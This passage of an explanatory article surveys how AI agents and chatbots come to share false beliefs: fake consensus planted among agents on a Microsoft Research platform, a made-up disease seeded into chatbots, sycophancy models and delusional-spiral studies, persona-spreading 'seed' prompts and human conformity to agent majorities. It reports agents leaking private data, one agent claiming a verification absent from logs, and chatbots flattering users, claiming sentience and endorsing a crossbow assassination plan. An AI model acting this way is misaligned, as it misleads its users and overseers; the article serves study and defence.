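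In another test, agents that received a made-up story sought confirmation from others before acting. This is normally sensible, but the accounts that confirmed the story all belonged to the attacker. Many agents then handed over private information, and one reported completing a verification that did not appear in the system's logs. In the calculation above, the confirmations should have multiplied the odds by one, because they would have arrived whether the story was true or false. These agents believed they had verified the story, whereas an agent that hadn't checked at all might have stayed doubtful.

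### Agents that resisted, and the proposed defences

Some agents refused to treat agreement as proof. One wrote that "a chorus is not a credential", and another called the attempt "social engineering by consensus". A few also grew more watchful over time without being told to look out for attacks. One began posting regular warnings about suspicious content. Another wrote a privacy manifesto that became one of the forum's top posts. Other agents later echoed its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before.

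Microsoft Research calls these early signs of a defence, which seems about right. It doesn't report what share of agents resisted or how much less often the attacks succeeded. The manifesto also gained influence through votes and repetition, which is how the false accusation had spread. Agents that adopted it may have understood the reasons for caution or just picked up a popular phrase. If they only picked up the phrase, an attacker could promote a harmful rule in the same way.

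The proposed defences work at several levels:

- The platform should keep records of which agent told what to whom, and limit how fast and how far a message can travel. It should also quarantine messages that seem to be spreading by themselves, and check that accounts which look independent really are.
- An agent should require a stated reason before it acts, and shouldn't believe a claim merely because several peers repeat it.
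- Developers should train models to treat messages from other agents as untrusted input, and to refuse instructions that conflict with what their users want.
- People need a reliable way to step in.

Microsoft Research bases these proposals on its case studies and hasn't published a test of them. A limit on how fast messages spread would also slow down true warnings, including the ones that helped agents resist. A model trained to distrust its peers may reject true reports, which is the trade-off that Basta and colleagues measured.

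### Signs of truth that an outsider can fake

Citation, reputation and agreement are useful signs that a claim is true, and nobody could manage without them. A dermatologist can't repeat every study before mentioning it, and a chatbot that ignored thinly documented conditions would fail people with a real but rare disease. These signs are useful because they usually result from someone checking the claim. A citation suggests that another expert has read the source and judged it sound, a trusted colleague's statement suggests that the colleague has looked into the matter, and agreement suggests that several people have reached the same view separately.

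In both cases the outsider produced signs of credibility without the evidence that normally supports them. Osmanovic Thunström's team cited papers that didn't exist, and the genuine citation in *Cureus* followed although no one had examined the disease. On Microsoft's platform, the trusted agent had earned its reputation through its own past behaviour, but the accusation came from someone else. The agents that agreed had either copied the claim or belonged to the attacker.

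Moldoveanu and Baum (2026) argue in *Adversarial Social Epistemology for Assemblies of Humans and Large Language Models* that public claims rest on chains of testimony, inference and institutional approval, and that deceivers exploit the commitments that normally make such claims trustworthy. They argue that familiar accounts of echo chambers and spreading misinformation don't capture this. Both cases fit the pattern they describe. People didn't have to be generally gullible to believe in bixonimania, because trusting a preprint with a university's name on it is usually safe.

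The cases differ in how much work the outsider had to do. On Microsoft's platform, the attacker helped spread the accusation at first, and then other agents spread it themselves. Osmanovic Thunström says she ran no campaign and only "sprinkled" the name in a few places. The most valuable endorsement, in a peer-reviewed journal, came from people she had never contacted.

### Telling capture from honest error

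Bixonimania counts as epistemic hijacking because its inventor intended to mislead AI systems and chose signs of reliability for that purpose. She did so as a test, after consulting doctors and patients about how to limit the harm. But the only strong evidence of her intent is the jokes and her later explanation. Without these, the same two preprints could have come from an overeager researcher who had mistaken tired eyes for a new disease. The chatbots and the researchers in India repeated the claim with no apparent intent to deceive, so it would have looked like an ordinary mistake to a reader who got it from them.

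Even when an author admits that a report is fake, it may remain unclear who faked it and why. In 2025 the journal *Medicine* retracted a case report about a man with his heart in his abdomen. The Scientist's *Tin Man Syndrome Paper Retracted, Author Admits to Fake Report* says the case came from a decade-old April Fools' joke. One of the report's authors then told Retraction Watch (2025) that the case wasn't real and that someone had faked it "to destroy authors' reputation". That would make the authors victims of sabotage. A simpler explanation is that someone on the team copied the joke, knowingly or not, and the published report doesn't show which explanation is right.

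False citations also appear without anyone intending to deceive. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) describes an audit that flagged thousands of suspected fabricated references in published biomedical papers. These references had plausible titles and authors, but the papers they cited did not exist, and their identifiers led to unrelated work. In one paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. Language models are known to invent references, so most of these were probably accidents. But an invented reference that supports an invented disease looks much like those that Osmanovic Thunström's team wrote on purpose.

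A source's behaviour over time may be better evidence of an attack than the claim itself. An attacker may respond to a correction with a new version of the claim, which doesn't happen when the error is honest. New accounts that all appear at once and vouch for one another are also suspicious. Only someone who can see the whole network is likely to notice these patterns, and Microsoft Research found nothing in the forum activity that linked the false accusation to its real source.

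An agent doesn't need to know anyone's intent to decide how much to believe a claim, because a copied report adds no evidence whether the copying was innocent or planned. Intent matters more for how the group responds. Correcting the record may be enough after an accident, but after an attack the group also has to find the accounts or pages involved and expect another attempt.

### What an independence check would have caught

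A source-independence check traces every report to its origin and counts reports with the same origin once. It needs the kind of record that Xie and colleagues' lineage software keeps. For bixonimania, the trace would have been short. Banchhor and colleagues cite only the second preprint for the disease. Both preprints list Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep as authors and the same invented university as funder. One reference in the first preprint is credited to a "Bixonimania Research Foundation", but its link leads to the Medium account that published the blog posts. The check would have counted the five documents as one, and the belief in the earlier example would have been 17% instead of 98%.

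That is still too high for a disease that doesn't exist, but the check couldn't have lowered it further, because it would have given the same result for a real rare disease discovered by a single honest research group. The result could still have changed what chatbots told people. Copilot could have answered that one group had described the condition, in papers nobody had reviewed.

Checking whether references exist is simpler and catches a different problem. It would find many of the fabrications in the biomedical audit, since their identifiers lead to the wrong papers. It would also have exposed the invented literature that the preprints cite. It would not have stopped the citation in *Cureus*, because the preprint was online at the address given. To catch that problem, someone had to read the preprint as far as the description of its participants.

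On Microsoft's platform, tracing the 299 comments to their sources would have led most of them back to one post by an agent with no first-hand evidence. The details that other agents invented would have been harder to dismiss, because each looked like a separate eyewitness report, but someone could have checked them against the platform's message logs. If the accused agent had asked another for access permissions, the logs would contain the request.

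The confirmations from captured accounts would have passed a check that looked only at account names. To catch them, the platform has to know who controls each account, which the agents can't see. But an agent could check an unexpected request with its own user, or with a contact it had before the story arrived, and ignore any confirmation from accounts that the sender recommends.

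## One person, one chatbot and a growing delusion

Even a group as small as one person and one chatbot can also develop false beliefs without an outsider misleading it. In early 2025 Eugene Torres, an accountant, began using a chatbot for office work. He had no history of mental illness, but within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) retell his story and report that the Human Line Project, a community for people harmed by chatbots, has documented almost 300 similar cases. They use the term "delusional spiralling" for what happens when long conversations with a chatbot leave someone highly confident of an outlandish belief. Newspapers often call it "AI psychosis".

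The simplest form of group self-delusion involves one person and one chatbot. The person has no majority to follow, as they would with several AI agents, so researchers usually suspect sycophancy. Chandra and colleagues built a mathematical model to find out whether sycophancy could mislead even a user who reasons perfectly.

### The model

The model concerns a single yes-or-no question. Suppose Nora wonders whether a vaccine is dangerous. It is in fact safe, but she starts out undecided, with a 50% belief in each answer. Every round of the conversation has four steps:

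1. Nora states an opinion. The chance that she says "dangerous" equals her current belief that the vaccine is dangerous.
2. The chatbot looks up two facts, such as the result of a new study and a report of how one child reacted. Because the vaccine is safe, each fact has a 60% chance of pointing towards safety and a 40% chance of pointing towards danger. If the vaccine were dangerous, these chances would be the other way round.
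3. The chatbot reports one fact to Nora.
4. Nora updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

When the chatbot replies impartially, it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully. When it replies sycophantically, it reports whatever would most raise Nora's belief in the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to invent something. It isn't trying to convince her of any particular opinion, so if she changes her mind, it supports the new one. The share of replies that are sycophantic is called π. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 measurement of 50% to 70% for leading models of the time.

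Nora assumes at first that the chatbot is impartial. A report of danger would then be 1.5 times as likely if the vaccine were dangerous (60% against 40%), so each one multiplies her odds of danger by 1.5. Each report of safety divides them by 1.5. Here is how a conversation might begin if every reply is sycophantic:

| Round | Nora says | Chatbot reports | Her belief in danger afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
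| 1 | Dangerous | Danger | 60% |
| 2 | Dangerous | Danger | 69% |
| 3 | Safe | Safety | 60% |
| 4 | Dangerous | Danger | 69% |
| 5 | Dangerous | Danger | 77% |
| 6 | Dangerous | Danger | 84% |

If Nora keeps saying "dangerous", her belief passes 99% in round 14, when she has heard 12 more reports of danger than of safety. Chandra and colleagues use 99% as the level at which someone might act on a false belief, for example by cancelling a vaccination. Nora does the arithmetic correctly, but she treats the reports as evidence about the vaccine when they depend only on what she has just said. The more strongly she believes the vaccine is dangerous, the more often she says so, and the more support she gets.

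Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each of 11 levels of sycophancy. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the users became 99% sure of the falsehood. The other half, who happened to lean towards the truth early on, became just as sure of it, with no better evidence. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, significantly more users spiralled into false belief than with an impartial chatbot.

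To separate the effect of flattery from that of invention, they also simulated a chatbot that makes up facts at random, whatever the user says. It misled fewer users at every level. When all its reports were coin flips, about 23% of users reached 99% confidence within 100 rounds, compared with 50% for the sycophantic chatbot.

### A chatbot that can only tell the truth

Preventing chatbots from inventing facts, an obvious remedy, would still leave room for sycophancy. The sycophantic chatbot in the model would have to choose between the two true facts it has found, but it could choose the one Nora would like.

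When Nora says "dangerous", the truthful sycophant reports danger if at least one of the two facts points that way, which happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). An impartial chatbot would report danger only 40% of the time. When she says "safe", the sycophant reports danger only if both facts point that way, which happens 16% of the time. While Nora is undecided, these figures average out to 40%, the same as for an impartial chatbot, so most reports correctly point to safety. But once her belief in danger passes about 71%, she says "dangerous" so often that most of the reports she hears also point to danger, and more conversation tends to make her more wrong.

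The model is simple enough that we can calculate how many users ever become 99% sure of the falsehood. The figures below allow unlimited rounds, so they are upper limits for a 100-round conversation.

| Share of replies that are sycophantic | Chatbot can invent facts | Chatbot can only select true ones |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Half | 31% | 6% |
| All | 50% | 15% |

The remedy therefore prevents most of the harm in the model, but a chatbot that never says anything false can still mislead many times more people than an impartial one.

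Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested selective truth on real people. They asked 557 participants to work out the hidden rule that the numbers 2-4-6 follow. The rule was that all three numbers were even, though a natural first guess is "even numbers that go up by two". Over three rounds, participants stated a guess and their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and a chatbot running GPT-5.1 showed them more sets of numbers.

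| Sets the chatbot showed | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| GPT-5.1's own choice, without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The sets chosen to fit a guess also obeyed the true rule, so a participant who saw 8-10-12 had not been told anything false. Participants did about as badly with the ordinary chatbot as with the one instructed to confirm their guesses. About seven in ten participants who saw random numbers still missed the rule, but they became much less sure of themselves.

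The comparison has some weaknesses. About 16% of the random group gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. The difference in discovery rates between the confirming and contradicting chatbots could be due to chance. A five-minute number puzzle also has little in common with a belief that someone's life depends on.

Batista and Griffiths also prove a result that resembles the martingale theorem for debates. If a chatbot draws its examples from whatever hypothesis each user holds, ideal users each grow more certain, but the average belief across many of them in each hypothesis, including the true one, stays the same.

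### A user who knows about the flattery

The other remedy is to warn people. In this version of the model, Nora knows exactly how a sycophantic reply works but not how often the chatbot gives one. She starts by treating every level of sycophancy as equally likely and updates her beliefs about both the chatbot and the vaccine after each reply.

The warning helps a great deal. If Nora starts undecided and her picture of the chatbot is correct, she can become 99% sure of something false in at most one conversation in 99, averaged over all the levels of sycophancy she considered possible. Without the warning, the rate was 31% when half of the replies were sycophantic. When the chatbot flatters very often, an informed user soon notices, stops relying on it and stays unsure about the vaccine.

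Chandra and colleagues found that spiralling was significantly more common with a chatbot that gave sycophantic replies 10% to 50% of the time than with an impartial one. They compare the user to a judge who knows that a prosecutor selects the evidence. The judge can allow for this on average, but the prosecutor can still obtain more convictions than an impartial investigation would.

With both remedies together, the rate was lower than for unwarned users but still above the baseline when at least 20% of replies were sycophantic. Surprisingly, a truthful sycophant misled informed users more often than one that invented facts. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selective truth is harder to detect, and the numbers in the model support this. When Nora always says "dangerous", a fully sycophantic but truthful chatbot agrees 64% of the time. An impartial chatbot would agree almost as often, 60%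 of the time, if the vaccine really were dangerous. Nora could tell the two apart by sometimes saying "safe". The sycophant would agree with that 84% of the time, while an impartial chatbot would agree only 40% of the time if the vaccine were dangerous. But she says "safe" less often as she becomes more convinced of the danger.

Real users are in a worse position than Nora, who knows the chatbot's method and never miscalculates. Torres and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a mathematical discovery, both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them, but their delusions kept growing. Chandra and colleagues also cite studies in which some people noticed the flattery and liked it.

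### Sycophantic advice about ordinary quarrels

Most people who ask a chatbot for advice don't become deluded, but its agreement may still affect their judgment. The best evidence is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led study in *Science*. It first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. In a set of 2,000 Reddit posts where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of the harmful acts that users described, such as forging a signature.

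Cheng and colleagues then ran three randomised experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the person Reddit readers had blamed in a dispute, then read a reply that endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot for eight turns. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship.

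| Experiment | People | Effect of sycophancy on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, reply credited to a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The effects were smallest for real conflicts, perhaps because people already had firm views about them. When participants wrote a letter to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one. A warmer tone did not change the effect on people's judgments. Participants trusted advice less if they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced their judgments just as much.

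Participants also rated the sycophantic replies as 9% to 15% better and were 13% more willing to come back for similar advice. That gives companies a reason to keep their chatbots agreeable. Many described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair", and in the second experiment sycophancy had a stronger effect on those who thought their adviser was objective.

The experiments compared approving replies with disapproving ones and left out neutral replies because participants tended to read them as approval. So the effect sizes combine the influence of flattery and criticism. Cheng and colleagues also measured people's intentions immediately after a single session, so the results can't show whether the effects last or build up.

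### What long delusional conversations contain

To see what happens over months, researchers need complete chat logs from people who spiralled. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) uses such logs from 19 people, many of whom came from the Human Line Project. The logs contain 391,562 messages, and most of those from an identifiable model involve GPT-4o. A language model labelled every message, and its labels agreed moderately well with the researchers' own.

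About 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. The chatbots claimed or implied they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and attributed great importance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%. Messages that expressed romantic interest predicted that the rest of the conversation would last more than twice as long. Moore and colleagues kept only logs that showed signs of delusion, so these figures don't measure how common such conversations are.

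Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used logs from the same project to study who influences whom. In their statistical model, each delusional message raises the odds that later messages are delusional, and this influence fades with every turn. For each of the four routes the influence can take, the table shows how much the accumulated influence typically multiplied the odds, and how many of the affected speaker's turns it took for the influence of one message to halve.

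| Route | Typical effect on the odds | Turns to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot to its own later messages | × 3.0 | 2.5 |
| User to their own later messages | × 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Chatbot to user | × 1.5 | 0.8 |
| User to chatbot | × 1.3 | 0.5 |

A delusional message from the user had the strongest immediate effect on the chatbot, but that effect soon faded. The chatbot's consistency with its own earlier messages did most to keep the delusion going. The statistical model fitted the data much worse when it left out chatbots' influence on users.

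This differs from the sycophant that Chandra and colleagues simulated. When Nora said "safe" in round 3, the chatbot immediately supported her. A chatbot that tries to stay consistent might instead have repeated its earlier warnings, making it harder for her to change her mind. If so, developers also need to test whether a chatbot can recover after endorsing a delusion, since most tests measure only how it responds to one.

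Timing alone can't prove influence, however. Someone may spend an hour on a delusional theory and the next hour on a shopping list. Delusional messages from both sides would then cluster together even if neither side influenced the other. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that an unmeasured cause could explain such patterns. The labels are also rough, since human raters disagreed with about a third of the "delusional" labels on user messages.

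### Whose belief is it?

If the chatbot's messages help sustain a false belief, the belief may exist partly outside the person's head. The philosopher Lucy Osler defends this view in *Hallucinating with AI* (2025). She starts from the theory of distributed cognition, which holds that thinking can extend across people and the things they use. Its best-known example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes addresses in a notebook and looks them up as other people would recall them. On this theory, the notebook is part of Otto's memory. If he used a chatbot instead and it listed a nonexistent museum among his favourite places, the mistake would be a false memory of his, not just bad information.

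Osler's main case is Jaswant Singh Chail, who climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021 with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. In the weeks before, he had discussed the plan with Sarai, a companion he had created in the chatbot app Replika. Chail believed he was an assassin from the Star Wars films. Sarai told him it was impressed and he was well trained, and called his plan "very wise". Chail was later diagnosed with psychosis, and a court sentenced him for treason.

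Unlike the chatbot in Otto's case, Sarai did not introduce the error. Osler argues that it worked like a notebook in which Chail could record and develop his plan, and that it also seemed to be someone else who shared his view of the world. People normally check what is real against what others perceive, so an apparent companion can make a private fantasy seem like a shared fact. Psychiatrists have long observed that patients often don't act on their delusions, and Osler speculates that Sarai's approval may have helped Chail act on his.

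Osler's account doesn't require Sarai to have had beliefs, so it withstands the objection that there were none for Chail to share. Otto's notebook has no beliefs either, and the claim is only that it is part of the process by which he remembers. A simpler description is still possible, in which the delusion was entirely Chail's and the chatbot was one of its causes. The chat logs can't show which description is right, because the chatbot's messages would affect the user's under either one. Osler accepts that readers can reject distributed cognition and still agree that such conversations do more than pass on false information.

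On either description, fact-checking could catch the invented museum, but a chatbot can't easily check what a user says about their own life. If someone asks how to recover an inheritance their mother has hidden in Switzerland, the chatbot will probably assume the inheritance exists.

### Communities that share chatbot-made beliefs

Some of these beliefs spread beyond the original pair. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025), a post on the online forum LessWrong, describes communities of people who believed that their chatbots had "awakened". Lopez searched by hand through hundreds or possibly thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit. Lopez found almost no examples from before January 2025 and a sudden rise at the start of April, mostly among users of GPT-4o.

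In the typical case, a user announced that a chatbot character had become conscious, and then posted long mystical texts that it had written. Spirals were such a common theme that Lopez calls the characters "Spiral Personas". They spread in several ways:

- Users shared "seeds", short prompts designed to bring out a similar character in someone else's chatbot. Lopez tried a few with ChatGPT 5, and about half of them worked.
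- They saved "spores", files describing one particular character, so that it could reappear in a new conversation or a different company's model.
- They set up forums and websites, where some of them copied messages back and forth so that two characters could talk.
- Some published texts in the hope that developers would train future models on them.

Lopez calls many of the characters parasitic because they reinforce their users' false beliefs and get them to spread those beliefs. The word doesn't imply intent, since biological parasites have none. Lopez stresses that psychosis was the exception and that some of the relationships seemed harmless.

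One commenter objected that the post hardly examines what the users believe. If they think a conscious being needs their help, the commenter argued, then posting its messages is misguided kindness and need not be called an infection. Another replied that ideas can spread in the same way whether or not they are true. These views are compatible, because a chatbot's claim to be conscious may spread by making people want to help. *Persona Parasitology*, a later post, considers what the comparison with parasites predicts, a question Lopez left open.

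The post records one careful observer's findings, without a comparison group. Lopez could find only people who posted in public, and couldn't tell how many others used the same prompts and lost interest. The post lists heavy cannabis use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors, but nobody counted how common these were among similar users who were unaffected. Some of the account holders may have been playing a role. Lopez also links a decline in August 2025 to OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o, but activity did not return to its earlier level when the company brought the model back days later. Many users suspected that the restored model was a weaker version, which might explain why activity stayed lower.

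Lopez suggests that the themes arose independently in most cases, since users were upset to find that others had insights they thought were their own. But these users mostly talked to the same model, and some started from the same prompts, so their chatbots could easily have produced similar themes. A user who meets ten strangers with the same revelation may count them as ten independent confirmations, even if they all came from the same model. That would be the same double-counting that made bixonimania look well established, though Lopez's observations don't show how often people reason this way.

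### What clinical evidence can say about cause

Hospital records give a better idea of how often clinicians see such cases. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 patients with a psychotic disorder whose chatbot use had, according to the notes, made their psychosis worse. That is about one in 7,700 of the total.

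In 18 of the 28 cases, the chatbot seemed to have amplified symptoms the patient already had. It seemed to have set off symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases. In another six, AI had become the subject of the delusion. For 17 of the 28 patients (61%), this was their first psychotic episode, compared with three of 17 patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned harmless chatbot use. Bergson and colleagues conclude that people may be especially vulnerable early in the illness. But clinicians may also ask more questions and write more down when they first meet a patient, which could explain some of the difference.

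The true number could be considerably higher, because the search could find only what patients mentioned and clinicians recorded. All but four of the interactions were documented after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. This fits the suspicion that a sycophantic model was partly to blame, but more than half of the study period came after the release, and many more people were using chatbots by then. Bergson and colleagues say that their design can't establish cause.

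Single cases also leave the cause unclear. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradicted medical advice. Drugs had brought on his episode, so he might have become just as ill without the chatbot. Psychosis can also increase chatbot use, since someone who is becoming psychotic may sleep less, withdraw from friends and talk to a chatbot all night. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, concludes that the evidence so far can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

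Randomised experiments show that agreeable chatbots make ordinary people more confident within minutes. No one knows whether months of such conversations can turn a passing idea into a clinical delusion, and an experiment that tried to produce one would be unethical. Bergson and colleagues recommend following patients over time and collecting their chat logs, which could at least show whether the symptoms or the heavy chatbot use came first.

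## People deciding together with several AI agents

A person who consults several AI agents at once may give in to the majority, as Asch's participants gave in to the actors. The pressure to agree should be weaker with AI agents because people have little reason to care whether a program approves of them. But people may also regard the agents as experts, which could make them more likely to agree, and a company can easily create a majority by running five copies of one model.

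### One, three or five advisers

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, recruited 348 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Each person judged 50 cases of one kind: whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet a partner again. For each case, they answered, read the AI advice and answered again. In the main experiment, 260 people each had one, three or five AI advisers.

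The advisers were decision trees, which sort cases by a series of simple tests. GPT-4o wrote short explanations of each tree's decisions. Every tree was right on exactly 35 of the 50 cases, so a larger panel couldn't do better just by including a more accurate adviser.

Before they saw any advice, people were right 64% of the time on average. In the income task, final accuracy was 73.7% for people with three advisers and 70.6% for those with one. In the dating task, median accuracy was 68% with three advisers and 64% with one. Panel size made no significant difference to predictions about reoffending. Five advisers were not significantly better than one in any task, but this doesn't prove that five are worse than three, since each combination of task and panel size had only 26 to 32 people.

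Whether the advisers agreed had a larger effect than how many there were. For panels of three, the table shows the percentage of times that people who disagreed with the majority gave up their own answer.

| Task | Unanimous and right | Unanimous and wrong | Two to one, majority right | Two to one, majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90 | 79 | 46 | 40 |
| Reoffending | 54 | 58 | 31 | 25 |
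| Dating | 59 | 68 | 37 | 35 |

When one adviser dissented, people gave in to the majority about half as often, but they resisted right majorities about as much as wrong ones. In signal detection terms, dissent made people more reluctant to change their answers (a higher *c*) without making them much better at recognising good advice (*d′* stayed low). The figures for wrong panels are rough because each person saw few of them. Tsuchiya and Baba also didn't control when the advisers agreed, and advisers probably agreed more often on easy cases.

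Following a unanimous panel can be a reasonable response to evidence rather than conformity. If three independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, their unanimous answer is right 93% of the time, whereas a two-to-one majority is right only 70% of the time, like a single adviser. A careful person would therefore switch more often when all three agree. Tsuchiya and Baba think social pressure also played a part, and one participant wrote of a majority, "I felt I had to go along". But average ratings of pressure were between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6, and people who felt more pressure switched significantly more often in only one of the nine groups. Most participants were probably treating agreement as evidence, which is a mistake when the advisers make the same errors.

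Another 88 people received advice from three advisers with photographs, names and a conversational style. These features didn't significantly change people's accuracy or how often they followed the majority, but people felt more in charge of their decisions in the income task and found the advice more useful in the dating task.

### Agents that oppose people, support them or change sides

Many questions people discuss with AI have no agreed correct answer. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2024), 94 people discussed social issues with one, three or five agents that all held the same opinion. People felt more pressure and changed their opinions more with several agents than with one. Five agents had no more influence than three, and more people in the five-agent group rejected the agents' arguments and moved further from the agents' opinion.

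Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, varied whether the agents agreed. They put 127 people from Britain and the United States into a group chat with three agents running GPT-4o. Each person discussed a factual statement and a question of values, such as a choice of policy, in four rounds of chat each. Throughout, people rated their opinion from −50 to +50 and their confidence from 0 to 100. There were three versions:

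- All three agents opposed the person throughout.
- One agent opposed the person and two supported them throughout.
- One agent opposed the person at first, and the two supporters changed sides in rounds 3 and 4.

The table shows average changes over the four rounds, calculated from the coefficients in Lee and Lee's statistical model. The opinion columns count movement in either direction.

| Agents | Opinion, factual | Opinion, values | Confidence, factual | Confidence, values |
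|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three oppose | 31 | 11 | +16 | +5 |
| One opposes, two support | 24 | 11 | +10 | +8 |
| Supporters change sides | 18 | 11 | +20 | +9 |

On factual questions, the agents' agreement made a large difference to how far opinions moved, and three opposing agents also changed people's minds sooner. Agreement made no difference to how far opinions moved on questions of values. Lee and Lee describe the change as smallest with a single opposing agent, but their model's estimate is lower when the supporting agents changed sides, even after the last round.

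Confidence on factual questions, by contrast, rose most when the supporters changed sides one by one, and it ended well above the level in the group with a single lasting opponent (a standardised difference of 0.77). Lee and Lee suggest that growing agreement can feel like growing evidence even when nobody has added any. Some participants instead suspected that the agents were copying one another or following a script.

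Some people became surer of their original view, which cancelled out much of the shift in others. Even when all three agents opposed them on a factual question, only 10 of 41 people moved steadily towards the agents. Seven became surer of their own view, and 24 went back and forth. The coefficients imply a net shift away from people's first opinions of about 12 points with three opponents and 13 points with one opponent and two supporters. A lone dissenter may therefore be as persuasive as a united group. Some participants dismissed their two supporters as "yes-men" and thought the dissenter was more independent.

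The experiment had no group that rated the same questions repeatedly without agents, so some of the change may have come from thinking about the topic for longer. It also measured how much people's ratings changed, not whether they became more accurate.

An agent can also influence people by being persuaded in front of them. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Sasaki and Inaba (2025) had an agent urge 480 people to eat more healthily. In three of the four versions, a second agent, Yuu, joined the chat as a fellow listener and expressed doubts. In two of these, Yuu accepted the advice on the third turn, and people's acceptance jumped on the same turn. However, participants rated their acceptance only afterwards, while rereading the conversation.

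Sasaki and Inaba also compared people's eating habits before the chat with their intentions afterwards, on a scale from 1 to 5. Among people who had first had a friendly chat with Yuu, the change was 0.63 points larger when Yuu was persuaded than when it wasn't. But people with no fellow listener changed 0.36 points more than those with an unpersuaded Yuu, and not significantly less than those with a persuaded one. The evidence is therefore stronger that a doubtful companion makes people change less than that a convinced one makes them change more.

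### Who adapts to whom in a mixed group

In these experiments, one person faced several agents. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, varied the proportion of people and agents in groups of 24. For 40 rounds, members worked in random pairs. Both members of a pair saw the same abstract shape, described it in one sentence, then saw each other's sentence and a score for how similar the two were. People earned more when the sentences matched. They knew that a partner might be an AI, but not how many agents were in the group.

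Agreement in the table is the average similarity of the members' final descriptions, where 1 means identical.

| Agents among the 24 members | Agreement | Who moved further towards the other side |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | – |
| 3 | 0.75 | Agents, but not significantly |
| 8 | 0.53 | People |
| 12 | 0.59 | People |
| 18 | 0.73 | People |

A few agents helped people agree, but larger numbers disrupted agreement. When agents were a large majority, the group agreed again, but it adopted the agents' way of describing things. The group with three agents described the shape with words like "rabbit" and "sit", while the group with 18 used words like "triangle" and "square".

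Chen and colleagues attribute this to the agents being copies of one model, so that they wrote similar sentences from the start and then changed them less than people did. In a group with many agents, a person kept meeting partners who used nearly the same wording, and the easiest way to earn money was to adopt it. When Chen and colleagues replaced the eight agents with a smaller model that was less consistent from round to round, agreement rose from 0.53 to 0.73.

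People seem to have partly noticed the agents' influence. Those in the group with 18 agents rated AI's role in leading the final description higher than those in the group with three, although the difference fell just short of significance. They also agreed less with the description their group had settled on. In groups with up to 12 agents, people were less willing to adopt a sentence if they thought an AI had written it, but in the group with 18 they preferred sentences they thought came from AI.

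These results come from only one group for each number of agents, and the group with 18 agents included just six people. A single group can settle on an unusual description by chance, so the dip in the middle may not reappear if the experiment is repeated. The high agreement with 18 agents is also partly automatic, because 55% of the possible pairs in that group are two copies of the same model.

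Converging on the same wording is not an error in itself. A shape can look like a rabbit and also consist of triangles, and members who copied each other were doing what the game rewarded. It would be an epistemic failure if the shared wording contained a false claim, or if members took its popularity as evidence that it was true. The experiment shows that agents can lead a group without persuading anyone, just by being numerous, similar and slow to change.

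### How agents treat people's answers

People also influence agents. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested whether models give more weight to other AIs than to people. They gave 12 freely downloadable models questions with one correct answer, together with the answers of seven supposed peers who had all chosen the same wrong one. They counted how often a model switched from the answer it gave when alone to the peers' answer.

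Some versions of the prompt assigned the model to a group and labelled each peer as a member of the same group or a different one. Without these labels, the models conformed 13.3% of the time.

| Groups named in the prompt | Wrong majority from the model's own group | Wrong majority from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistants and people | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| The model's own family and GPT models | 16.4% | 6.9% |
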